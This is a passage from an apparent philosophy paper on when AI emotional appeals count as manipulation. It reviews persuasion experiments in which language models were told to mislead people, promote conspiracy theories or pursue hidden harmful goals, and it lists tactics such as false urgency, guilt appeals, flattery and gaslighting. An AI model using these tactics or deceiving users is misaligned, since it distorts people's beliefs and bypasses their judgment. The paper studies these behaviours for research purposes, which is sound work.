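Grundmann's own example fits the second view better. If soldiers tortured a prisoner, the horrible details are a large part of what made it wrong, and someone who knows only that they "mistreated" him has missed most of the reason to condemn them. But details can be horrible without being relevant. A close-up video of a life-saving operation might convince people that surgery is cruel. Both cases are upsetting, so we have to tell them apart by whether the details bear on the conclusion. Grundmann leaves some room for this distinction in a note,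 where he mentions that one could direct a person's attention to the relevant evidence so that she responds to reasons. He treats this as a milder kind of help than nudging her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics that people commonly call manipulation, and several make sense only if emotions can be fitting. One is to put someone in an emotional state that makes an option "seem more appropriate than it really is." An emotion that made the option seem as appropriate as it is would not match that description. The list also includes making someone feel guilty, with the caveat that this may not be manipulative if she is planning something seriously immoral. Noggle's ideals for emotion make a similar allowance.

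### Why a ban would be too broad

Forbidding AI systems from ever influencing beliefs through emotion would avoid these questions but rule out too much, as we saw with other attempts to define manipulation as non-rational influence.

A warning picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can help a smoker take a known danger seriously, but it can also make her overestimate that danger. The effect may depend on what she believed before she saw the picture.

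In an invented example, a disease kills 15 in 100 long-term smokers. Anna thinks it kills 5 in 100, and Ben thinks it kills 30. After seeing the picture, Anna raises her estimate to 15 and Ben raises his to 45. Both decide to quit. A trial that measured only intentions would record two successes. Measuring beliefs about risk as well would show that Anna's estimate had become correct while Ben's error had doubled from 15 points to 30. Ben may well live longer because of his mistake, which matters a great deal for public health but doesn't make his belief more accurate.

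Even Anna was lucky in a way, because a picture of a lung looks the same whether the disease is common or rare. The picture might have raised her estimate just as much if the true figure had been 5. To learn how common the disease is, she needs a number with the picture.

An appeal to the Golden Rule also works through feeling. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should tell his sister that he has sold their late mother's piano. The chatbot asks how he would feel if he heard such news from a stranger. The thought makes him uncomfortable, and he decides to call her. His discomfort is evidence of how she is likely to feel, though it would mislead him if she had always hated the piano. Forbidding the chatbot to ask would be strange, since people have long taught one another to consider others in this way.

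Grundmann also cites the 2015 news photographs of a dead refugee child on the coast of Bodrum, Turkey. He presents them as a nudge because they aroused empathy and substantially increased the European public's readiness to help refugees. But grief was a fitting response to the child's death, and the death was relevant to whether to help. Many readers presumably knew already that refugees were drowning. For some of them, the photographs may have added no new reason to help but corrected how much weight they gave to a reason they already had. The photographs could not show how many people had drowned, however, and a reader who inferred the number from the strength of her grief would have been guessing.

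Removing emotion doesn't guarantee a neutral result either. A patient who reads "10 in 100 die" in a list of routine information may feel no fear of a serious danger, which is as inappropriate as being too afraid of a small one.

Some written standards for AI systems nevertheless come close to banning emotional appeals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on building values into a model from the start of its training, includes a standard that allows influencing people only through legitimate means, which it lists as evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. It lists emotional manipulation as a violation. Neither list includes fitting emotional appeals, so it is unclear how the standard applies to the piano.

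### Four appeals to one patient

Suppose the health assistant makes one of four emotional appeals to the patient deciding whether to have the operation. As before, 10 in 100 patients die, and the operation is the better choice for her.

- In the fair warning, the assistant notices that she is treating the operation as routine. It reminds her that 10 in 100 patients die and suggests that she think about what this could mean for her family. She becomes afraid, takes a week to think, and concludes that the operation is still the better choice.
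- In the rare-death story, it tells her the true story of a healthy mother of two who died from a reaction to the anaesthetic. Such reactions kill 1 patient in 1,000, and the overall figure of 10 in 100 already covers them. She is so shaken that she thinks they kill 5 in 100, and she concludes that the operation is wrong for her.
- In the guilt appeal, it tells her truthfully that the surgeon cancelled a holiday to operate on her. She would hate to let him down, and she comes to think that the operation is right for her.
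- In the false deadline, it tells her that she will lose her chance unless she books tonight, although waiting a month would make no difference. She panics and decides that the operation must be right for her.

The false deadline departs from the original surgery case, in which the assistant never states a falsehood. It is here for comparison.

| Appeal | Belief-outcome criterion | Agency-bypassing account |
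|---|---|---|
| Fair warning: accurate, relevant and proportionate | Passes, if the assistant is reliable | Passes |
| Rare-death story: accurate and relevant, but too strong | Fails, because her estimate of the risk is false | Fails if making deliberation worse is enough; passes if the influence has to skip deliberation |
| Guilt appeal: accurate but irrelevant | Fails, because her belief doesn't rest on good reasons | Fails, except on the most literal reading |
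| False deadline: inaccurate | Fails, because her belief rests on a falsehood | Fails, except on the most literal reading |

The effect on the patient's family is part of why the risk of death matters to her, so the fair warning can mention them, though someone might object that this seems unfair. Her fear led her to consider the risk but did not decide for her, since she thought about it for a week and went ahead.

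The guilt appeal is also about something real, since the surgeon did cancel his holiday, and guilt would be fitting if the patient simply failed to turn up. His sacrifice is a reason to tell him promptly if she doesn't want the operation, but not a reason to think the operation would be good for her. Her belief that it would be good for her is true, and it might be safe if the assistant uses guilt only on patients who would benefit, much as Alicia used ugly photographs only because John was guilty. The belief still fails the belief-outcome criterion because it rests on guilt. On the agency-bypassing account, the problem is that the assistant added something to her deliberation that doesn't belong there.

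The false deadline makes her believe something untrue and takes away her time to think. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, includes a tactic called false urgency, in which a chatbot pressures people to act at once and so deprives them of time to reflect and check what they have heard. Under the belief-outcome criterion, the deadline is wrong because she falsely believes she has to book tonight. Under the agency-bypassing account, it is also wrong because she loses that time. If the deadline were real but the assistant had known about it for weeks and mentioned it only on the last evening, her belief about the deadline would be true, but she would still have lost the time.

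### The true story of a rare death

The rare-death story is harder to judge because everything in it is true and a patient has good reason to want to know about the reaction. To see what goes wrong, suppose she is willing to accept a risk of death of up to 12 in 100 in exchange for an end to her pain. The true risk is 10 in 100, so by her own standard she should have the operation. After hearing the story, she replaces the 0.1 in 100 who die from the reaction with 5 in 100:

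10 − 0.1 + 5 = 14.9

She now puts the total risk at about 15 in 100 and refuses.

Her sorrow for the woman who died is fitting, since a death's rarity doesn't make it less sad. How much fear for herself is fitting, though, depends on how likely the danger is as well as how bad it would be. The story gave her good reason for strong sorrow, but it also left her equally afraid. An accurate and relevant appeal can therefore arouse one emotion that fits the person in the story and another that doesn't fit the listener's own situation.

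The story fails the belief-outcome criterion because it left her with a false estimate of the risk, even if the assistant also gave the correct rate and she ignored it. Failing the criterion doesn't make the assistant a manipulator, any more than it did the doctor who relied on a flawed study. The assistant may have told the story only because she asked what could go wrong. Calling it a manipulator is more plausible if it chose the story because the story frightens people more than the rate does.

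The criterion can also count against the story when the patient ends up with the right number. Suppose another patient thought that such reactions never killed anyone, and the story happened to raise her estimate to the correct 1 in 1,000. If the true rate had been 1 in 100,000, the same story might have raised her estimate just as much. If the assistant could easily have told her an equally vivid story about a much rarer danger, her belief is unsafe even though it is true.

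The agency-bypassing account has more trouble with this case. The patient understood the story, thought about it and drew a conclusion, so on a literal reading nothing bypassed her reasoning. On a broader reading, an influence is manipulative if it makes a person's deliberation worse. The story then counts as manipulation, because it led her to refuse an operation she would have accepted if she had known the facts and kept her own values. The broader reading seems better here, because on the literal one an assistant could tell each patient whichever true story frightened her most without manipulating her.

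One good argument for telling the story is that "1 in 1,000" means very little to some people until they hear about someone it happened to. But that doesn't justify leaving her with an estimate 50 times too high. The assistant could tell the story, give the rate, and then ask what she now thinks the risk is. If she says 5 in 100, it can correct her.

She might accept the correction that the reaction kills 1 in 1,000 but still be too terrified to have the operation, because she can't stop thinking about the woman who died. Her estimate is then no longer a problem under the belief-outcome criterion. Whether the story's effect on her is a problem under the agency-bypassing account depends on how she regards her fear. Some people dread one way of dying more than others and stand by that on reflection. If she is one of them, she is choosing by her own values. But if she wishes the fear would go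 away so that she could do what she thinks best, the story has left her less able to act on her own judgment.

### Drawing attention to evidence or replacing it

The requirement that a belief rest on good reasons helps to separate appeals that use emotion well from those that don't. Fear can lead to a belief by at least two routes:

story → fear → attention to the death rate → belief

story → fear → belief

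On the first route, the fear helps cause her belief, but her reason for it is the death rate. The fear makes her look at the evidence again, as a friend might by telling her to reread the leaflet. On the second route, the fear replaces the evidence, much as Mia's dislike of John replaced the evidence from his trial.

To find out whether the facts or the emotion persuaded a patient, one could change the facts and leave the emotion alone. Suppose the assistant tells her that her operation uses a different anaesthetic, which cannot cause the reaction. The story is as sad as before. If she stops believing that the reaction threatens her, her belief rested at least partly on the facts. If she agrees that it can't happen to her but still insists, without another reason, that the operation is too dangerous, her belief probably came from fear.

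This doesn't settle whether a fact's influence on a belief is proportionate. The patient who hears the rare-death story might give up her belief as soon as she learns about the other anaesthetic, which would show that it rested on a relevant fact. But she had still given that fact 50 times its proper weight. Basing concerns which reasons moved her, not whether they moved her too much, so in this case the belief-outcome criterion depends mostly on its requirement that her estimate be true.

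An emotion can also be a good basis for one belief and a poor basis for another. Suppose the patient imagines missing her granddaughter's wedding and feels dread. The dread is evidence of how much the wedding matters to her, so it can properly support the belief that she would rather have the operation afterwards. But it is not evidence about how many patients die. An assistant that brings up the wedding is making a relevant appeal if the question is when to have surgery, but not if the question is how dangerous surgery is.

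### Emotional tactics in chatbots

Chatbots can use emotional appeals without anyone asking them to. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that in earlier studies, language models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority.

The paper's experiment tested whether people resist such tactics better when they can see them. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages, highlighted the wording, and explained what hidden incentive each tactic might serve. On average, their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without the interface.

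This result is much better than the one for warnings about AI-written political paragraphs, which had no reliable effect on how people used the text. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the better result is that the interface pointed to particular sentences as people read them. In a preliminary study with 12 volunteers, one participant said that the labels explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me." The participants also found the first version of the chatbot so obviously manipulative that the labels added little to what they had already noticed. The researchers therefore made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

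The experiment doesn't isolate emotional tactics. The preliminary version of the interface recognised 17 tactics, grouped as emotional, cognitive and social pressure. In the main experiment, people learned about the chatbot's hidden incentives as well as its tactics. They might have resisted just as strongly if they had learned only that the chatbot had an agenda.

The experiment also doesn't show whether people can tell a fitting appeal from an unfitting one after seeing a label. Every chatbot in it had a harmful objective, so resistance was always the right response. The researchers mention the risk that warnings make people distrust AI systems indiscriminately. One could test for this by labeling both the fair warning and the rare-death story "emotional pressure". If people discounted both equally, the label would protect them from an exaggerated fear but also make them ignore a reasonable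 one.

### An appeal to someone who is leaving

Companion apps, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, provide a contrast with the surgery case. Suppose a man tells his app that he is going to bed, and it replies that it will be so lonely without him. He feels bad and stays another half hour.

The accuracy of an app's claim that it will be lonely is doubtful. A human friend who says this knows from experience what loneliness is, but nobody has established that an app can be lonely at all. A developer who isn't sure that the app has feelings should not let it describe them with confidence.

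The appeal's effect on belief is even harder to find. He may not think that staying up is a good idea, or even that the app is really lonely. He just feels unable to leave. That leaves little for the belief-outcome criterion to assess, as with the patient who books an operation to stop the daily messages. The agency-bypassing account gives a clearer reason to object if he thinks he should be asleep, because the appeal kept him from acting on his own judgment.

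Over time, such appeals might become what *CogManip* calls dependency, a tactic that includes weakening a person's self-confidence, stressing how special the chatbot is, and belittling other sources of help. A few of these messages could change the person's beliefs, for example by convincing him that nobody else understands him, and the belief-outcome criterion would apply to those.

The same app could also appeal to his feelings in a way that isn't manipulative by either test. If he has told it that he slept three hours last night and has an exam in the morning, it might remind him how awful he felt the last time he took an exam that tired. This appeal is accurate and relevant, and it helps him do what he already meant to do.

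### Anthropic's rule for Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document from the AI company Anthropic, includes a rule meant to allow some emotional appeals and forbid others. The document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training, and acknowledges that the models may not always live up to it. The September 2026 paper *Constitutional adapters* quotes the rule.

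The rule lists the legitimate ways for Claude to change people's beliefs and actions. Besides evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, they include "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant." Claude should never use "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases." Anthropic describes manipulation as an attempt to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency."

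The requirement that appeals be accurate and relevant is close to the belief-outcome criterion, because accurate appeals are less likely to produce false beliefs and relevant ones are more likely to give people good reasons for what they believe. But the requirement applies to the appeal, not the resulting belief, so an appeal could meet it and still leave someone badly misinformed. The ban on exploiting weaknesses and biases belongs to the agency-bypassing account, as does the description of manipulation. That description leaves open whether bypassing someone's rational agency makes a means illegitimate, or whether we need another way to tell which means are illegitimate.

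The guilt appeal and the false deadline clearly break the rule, and the fair warning clearly doesn't. The rare-death story is accurate and relevant, so the first requirement permits it, but it may exploit a bias. Claude exploited one if it chose the story because vivid deaths make people overestimate risks, but probably not if it told the story to answer a question, even though the patient's estimate would be just as wrong. The story differs from the fair warning in proportion, which the rule doesn't mention.

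Some of Anthropic's other requirements cover part of the gap. Claude should never try to create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis, which would rule out telling the story to frighten her. But a model can give someone a false impression without trying to. Claude should also avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, but that requirement concerns how sure Claude sounds. Claude could be candid about the rate and still mislead her with the story.

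Anthropic also considers it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable telling the person how it is trying to influence her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. This test works well for a story that Claude picked because it would frighten her. It works less well when the effect is unintended, because Claude would have nothing awkward to disclose. People's reactions are also an imperfect guide, since a patient might be grateful for a story that badly misled her, or resent a fair warning because it spoiled her mood.

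Under the rule, Claude may appeal to self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to convince people that something is true. This makes sense, since the prospect of walking without pain is a reason to have an operation but not evidence that the operation is safe. The same distinction applies to emotions, such as the dread of missing a wedding, but the rule doesn't make it for them. One could read it into the word "relevant" by asking, each time, which belief or choice the emotion is relevant to.

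Anthropic seems to rely on some idea of proportion in one of its examples. An owner whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether he could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily tell him that nothing could have been done, but it could point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that his grief reflects how much he cared. Both points are true and may ease guilt that is stronger than his mistake deserves. The same words would be much harder to defend if he had starved the animal, presumably because his guilt would then be fitting.

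The rule covers only Claude's own attempts to influence people. If the patient's brother asked Claude to write a moving letter urging her to have the operation, Anthropic would have Claude decide whether to help based on the harm the letter might do, not on the rules about Claude's own honesty.

Using judgment to decide whether an emotional appeal is proportionate is consistent with Anthropic's general preference for good judgment over strict rules. Anthropic admits that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. A developer who wanted a standard that is easier to check could also require that an emotional appeal not make people's view of the facts less accurate, and could test this by asking people to estimate the risk before and after the appeal.

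This would catch the rare-death story, but it would be hard to apply to one of Anthropic's cases, in which a person facing a difficult diagnosis wants to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Anthropic thinks Claude may need to find out gently what she wants to know. If she doesn't want the odds, Claude can't use them to correct an exaggerated fear, and it can't ask her to estimate them without raising the subject she wanted to avoid. The best it can do may be to avoid telling frightening stories unless she asks for them.

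## Do beliefs changed by AI track the truth and rest on reasons?

A developer can ask patients to estimate a risk before and after an AI assistant's emotional appeal. Comparing their answers shows whether the appeal made them more accurate that time, but not whether the same assistant could easily have made them less accurate, what their new estimates are based on, or how the appeal affected their reasoning. Experiments on AI persuasion provide some evidence on these questions, although most were not designed to test a theory of manipulation.

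### What an experimenter would have to measure

To test safety, an experimenter needs the same assistant to argue for true claims with some people and for false claims with others. If the assistant is always right, she can't see what its listeners would have believed had it been wrong. But because she decides how often it argues for a falsehood, the experiment measures how well people tell its good arguments from its bad ones, not how easily it would have misled them in ordinary use. Anyone who counts the source as part of the method needs to know both, because the second is a fact about the source.

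To test whether a belief rests on the reasons an AI assistant gave, a researcher can remove those reasons or refute them. To remove them, she gives some people the assistant's usual arguments and others an assistant that tries to persuade without evidence. To refute them, she lets people form the belief, shows them that the assistant's claims were wrong, and sees whether they give it up. Neither test isolates the effect of the reasons. An assistant without evidence also differs from the usual one in tone and detail. After a refutation, people may drop the belief because they defer to whoever spoke last, or keep it because they have another good reason for it.

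Bypassing is harder to observe because it happens in someone's mind, so experimenters look for indirect signs. They can tell half the participants what the assistant is trying to do, which should weaken any influence that depends on going unnoticed. They can vary how long people have to think, or search transcripts for tactics such as guilt trips. But people may know an assistant's aim and still give in, extra time helps only those who use it to think, and a tactic in a transcript may have had no effect.

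### Do people resist an assistant that is wrong?

Four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come close to the design needed to assess safety. Participants answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with one right and one wrong answer. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an advisor, for up to five minutes each. In most conditions, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

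The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the model's earlier record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The model persuaded participants in 81 per cent of the conversations where it was right and 71 per cent of those where it was wrong.

Suppose those rates held for a health assistant that is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with a patient. It would change her mind in about 73 of the 90 cases where it was right and about 7 of the 10 where it was wrong. Of the 80 beliefs it changed, 73 would be true, or 91 per cent. Her own judgment would add only one percentage point to the assistant's 90 per cent accuracy. If the assistant were right in only half of the disagreements, about 53 per cent of the beliefs it changed would be true.

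Arguing for the truth had a larger advantage when people were confident in their answers. The researchers estimate that the advantage was about 1 percentage point for someone at the midpoint of the confidence scale and about 17 points for someone at 90 per cent. Most of this came from people who were confident and right, because they were harder to talk out of their answers. The result is only modestly reassuring, since people usually consult an assistant about things they don't know.

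In two experiments, an advisor's repeated mistakes made it less persuasive only when participants saw the correct answers. In the first, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last puzzle, an advisor that had been right four times out of four persuaded 95 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent for an advisor that had been wrong four times. In the second, 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers, and the two advisors persuaded 90 and 89 per cent respectively.

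A third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned who received this feedback. It ended with the puzzle that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. When students had received feedback, the model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time if its earlier advice had been reliable and 21 per cent if it had been unreliable. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients usually lack such feedback, because someone who has an operation never finds out how she would have fared without it.

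Jones and colleagues deliberately chose hard puzzles, and in the first three experiments people initially got only about half of them right, so these rates may be too high for questions people know something about. In the fourth experiment, which used paid online participants, human advisors succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. The model's rates were 78 and 63 per cent. People may defend false answers badly and so give themselves away, but the experiment was too small to establish that the gap between true and false answers is wider for human advisors.

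People often already have some views about conspiracy theories, which makes them a useful contrast. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model that was allowed to lie then argued for or against the theory. In an experiment with 814 people, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false, so most of the people who moved towards a theory became less accurate.

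An average rise of 12 points doesn't mean that people came to believe the theory. Many probably remained uncertain, and someone who is 60 per cent confident hardly has a belief that we could call safe or unsafe. Very large changes of mind were also more common when the AI argued against a theory. On average, though, the listeners' own thinking did little to favour the truth.

If listeners don't filter out falsehoods, the safety of their beliefs depends mostly on the source, and sources can differ widely even when given the same instruction. In a later experiment with 1,272 people, researchers told AI models to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 23.2, 16.1 and 20.9 points, respectively. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

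Someone who counts the source as part of the method can therefore say that people who believed GPT-5.2 used a better method than people who believed the other models, even if both groups reasoned in exactly the same way. The method was still imperfect, because GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in about a fifth of its conversations.

These results matter more for a real assistant if someone could easily have told it to mislead people. A company that runs a public chatbot can do this by adding a few sentences to the instructions that users never see. This may be very unlikely for a hospital's own assistant. An assistant could also be wrong without any such instruction, and these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

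### Can persuasion with accurate evidence be unsafe?

Costello and colleagues repeated their experiment with 818 people and told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and it raised belief by only 4.6 points. Its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

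Part of the drop came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as assigned. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in this group. In the other conversations, the model still had 64 per cent of its earlier effect.

Some people therefore moved towards a false conclusion after a largely accurate conversation. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points when the model was free to lie and by 5.1 when it wasn't. The researchers suggest that the model emphasised suggestive facts and left out context, like the assistant that reports three favourable facts out of ten. If they are right, evidence-based persuasion can produce unsafe beliefs, because the same selective use of accurate facts could easily lead people to a false conclusion.

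The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. An AI system did the fact-checking, and a few false claims remained even under the instruction to be accurate. Those claims may have accounted for a disproportionate share of the persuasion. Researchers could test this by writing messages in advance, having people check every sentence, and showing participants the same true sentences with and without the missing context.

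Whether beliefs changed by AI track the truth also depends on what developers optimise for. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the study found that the factual richness of responses mattered more for persuasion than personalisation or model size.

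These findings fit together if people are persuaded by a large amount of relevant-sounding information, whether or not all of it is true. In that case, training a health assistant to change as many minds as possible might produce one that makes more claims and checks fewer of them. Patients would then be able to cite more reasons for less reliable beliefs.

### What happens when the reasons are missing?

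*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether beliefs changed by AI rest on reasons. The researchers recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100, and had an AI argue against it. In the first experiment, 1,290 people took part in eight versions of the conversation, most of which changed a single feature.

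The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. In one version, the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. The model still said that the theory was false, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. Some of that drop may not have come from persuasion, since in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

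None of the other changes made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the researchers told the model to inform people and not to persuade them, and by 11.9 when they presented the conversation as a debate. It fell by 13.8 points when the model gave answers half as long, with about a third fewer factual claims. In the second experiment, with 903 participants, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. People therefore didn't need a long exchange or a friendly relationship with the chatbot to change their minds.

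This is what we would expect if people's new beliefs rested on the evidence, but it doesn't quite prove that they did. The version without evidence also lacked source citations and precise detail, and the model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims and first responders. Some people may have found this irritating or patronising. The experiment also compares averages, so it can't show what any one person's belief is based on.

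Evidence may persuade people whether or not it is good. In the other set of conspiracy experiments, a model with permission to invent evidence was about as persuasive as the same model arguing against the theories with mostly accurate claims. People seem to respond to reasons in both cases. But someone who believes a theory because of a study that doesn't exist lacks good reasons, which counts against the influence under the belief-outcome criterion even if she weighed the supposed study carefully. *Just the Facts* provides little evidence about this, because its AI argued only against conspiracy theories, which are mostly false.

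Jones and colleagues removed the reasons more completely. In their third experiment, some participants received only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. This persuaded 17 per cent of them to give up a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 42 per cent after a conversation and about 3 per cent expected by chance. The arguments evidently added a great deal, but some people changed their answers on an AI's word alone. That isn't always unreasonable, since a reliable source's word is a reason to believe something, but in this case the AI was wrong.

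### Refuting the reasons afterwards

After people talked to the AI that promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them that it had misled them. In a second conversation, an AI rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with GPT-4o and no instruction to be accurate, belief then fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 per cent to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the second.

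The correction worked, which is encouraging, but it is a flawed test of whether people's belief rested on the false claims. If people had given up only the support those claims provided, their belief should have returned to roughly its original level. It fell below that level, so the second conversation must have done something more. It may have given people new evidence against the theory, or they may have turned against anything a dishonest chatbot had told them.

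An experimenter could separate these effects by dividing people into three groups after the first conversation. She would tell the first group that the AI had misled them, without saying how. She would show the second that the claims the AI relied on were false, and the third that the AI had made an equally serious mistake about something irrelevant. If belief fell much further in the second group than in the others, it probably rested on those claims. If it fell equally in all three, people had mainly been trusting the AI.

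It also matters that these corrections came immediately, while the arguments were fresh. If someone corrected the assistant's claims a month later, a patient might no longer remember which of them had convinced her. She could agree that each was false and still prefer the operation because by then it seemed the obvious choice.

### Can people say what changed their minds?

A much simpler approach is to ask people for their reasons. *Just the Facts* had participants whose belief had fallen write a sentence or two about what they found persuasive. Most mentioned facts, evidence or logic that addressed their particular beliefs, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. These answers agree with the experimental results, which is some reason to take them seriously.

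However, the question assumed that something in the AI's comments had been persuasive. People whose belief had stayed the same or risen instead had to explain why the comments were unpersuasive. Both groups were explaining a number they had just entered, and it is more respectable to credit facts for a change of mind than to admit going along with a confident machine. The same people might have named the AI's authority if the researchers had listed it among several possible influences.

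Trust in AI did play some part. Costello and colleagues pooled 2,594 people from three experiments and found that the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs was about 2 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But the effect was still more than 10 points among people with fairly low trust, so trust can't explain most of it. Few people in the first experiment gave trust as a reason.

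What people say about an advisor can also differ from how they treat it. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, participants rated the advisor that had always been wrong in the first four conversations as wrong more often than the one that had always been right (an average of 4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They still went on to follow the two advisors equally often. A developer who relied on a survey might conclude that users had noticed an assistant's errors and were protecting themselves, when they were still following its advice.

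The participants were also poor at explaining the advisor's errors. The researchers had told it which answer to defend, but even participants who had seen the correct answers and knew it was repeatedly wrong thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them. So people's accounts are weak evidence about influence that works by hiding its purpose, which is the kind we most want to detect.

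### Looking for signs of bypassing

In one version of the conversation in *Just the Facts*, the researchers told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect. Most of the AI's influence therefore probably didn't depend on hiding its aim, though disclosure may still have made some difference.

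In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, labels that exposed the tactics of a chatbot with a harmful objective reduced the chatbot's influence far more. The contrast makes sense if knowing that someone wants to persuade you is a poor reason to reject good evidence but a better reason to reject flattery. A large drop in influence after disclosure would therefore suggest that the influence depended on something people wouldn't accept if they saw it, though disclosure may also make people suspicious of sound arguments.

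None of these persuasion experiments varied how long people had to think. The same team's earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs, from 2024, comes closest, and it found the effect largely unchanged two months later. People had plenty of time to reconsider and mostly didn't change back. But they may not have thought about it at all, and a belief that began with a bias can last just as long.

Another approach is to measure belief during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a claim after every message from an AI persuader. An AI system also rated each message for its use of logic, emotion and authority. About half the people whose beliefs they traced barely changed their minds. The rest changed their beliefs substantially early on, then partly reverted,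 which surveys taken only before and after the conversation would not have shown.

Asking people to rate their belief after every message could help show what moved them. If a patient's confidence in an operation jumped after the assistant praised her courage but stayed level when it explained the evidence, we would have reason to suspect that the praise changed her mind. But repeated ratings also remind people to keep thinking about the belief, so the measurement may itself protect them. Moore and colleagues had little data on which kinds of message worked. Among 32 people who discussed standard debate topics, appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion, and the effects of logic and emotion were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

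### Do manipulative tactics change beliefs?

The largest study of tactics, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defines manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately circumvents a person's capacity to reason or impairs it. Like El-Sayed and colleagues, it separates harmful processes from harmful outcomes, and it counts manipulation as harmful even when it fails to change anyone's mind.

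The researchers measured the two separately. To measure the process, they counted how often a model used any of eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making someone doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

To measure the outcome, they looked at changes in beliefs and at what people were willing to do afterwards.

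The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. In one group, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone or make up information. A third group read one-sided information on cards. Afterwards people could, for example, sign a petition or give up part of their payment in exchange for a trial of a supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictional.

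The researchers counted tactics only in the public policy conversations, using an AI judge they had checked against human ratings. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. Appeals to fear were among the most common tactics in both groups.

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but the researchers found no significant difference in how persuasive it was. This is evidence against the tactics being what changed people's minds. Both versions of the model generally had more influence than the cards. Results in the other two areas were mixed. The instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing view about investments and more people to switch supplements, but didn't detectably increase the number who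 switched investments. Nobody counted tactics in those conversations, so we don't know whether tactics explain the differences. The model without these instructions was told not to deceive people, which could also explain some of the differences.

Results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons. A model might appeal to fear because someone is already resisting, in which case the appeal would seem to cause a failure that would have happened anyway.

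Manipulative tactics and changes of belief therefore didn't reliably go together. On the agency-bypassing account, the tactics are still objectionable, because it is wrong to try to frighten someone out of thinking clearly whether or not the attempt succeeds. But a developer can't estimate how many people an assistant has misled by counting its manipulative tactics, or infer from a large change of belief that the assistant manipulated anyone.

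The result also depends on which tactics are counted. Flattery isn't among the eight, but in Jones and colleagues' experiments it was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the model flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would persuade her were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for what she had said first. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. But praise for someone's intelligence gives her no reason to think that the advisor's answer is right, so it could plausibly bypass her reasoning.

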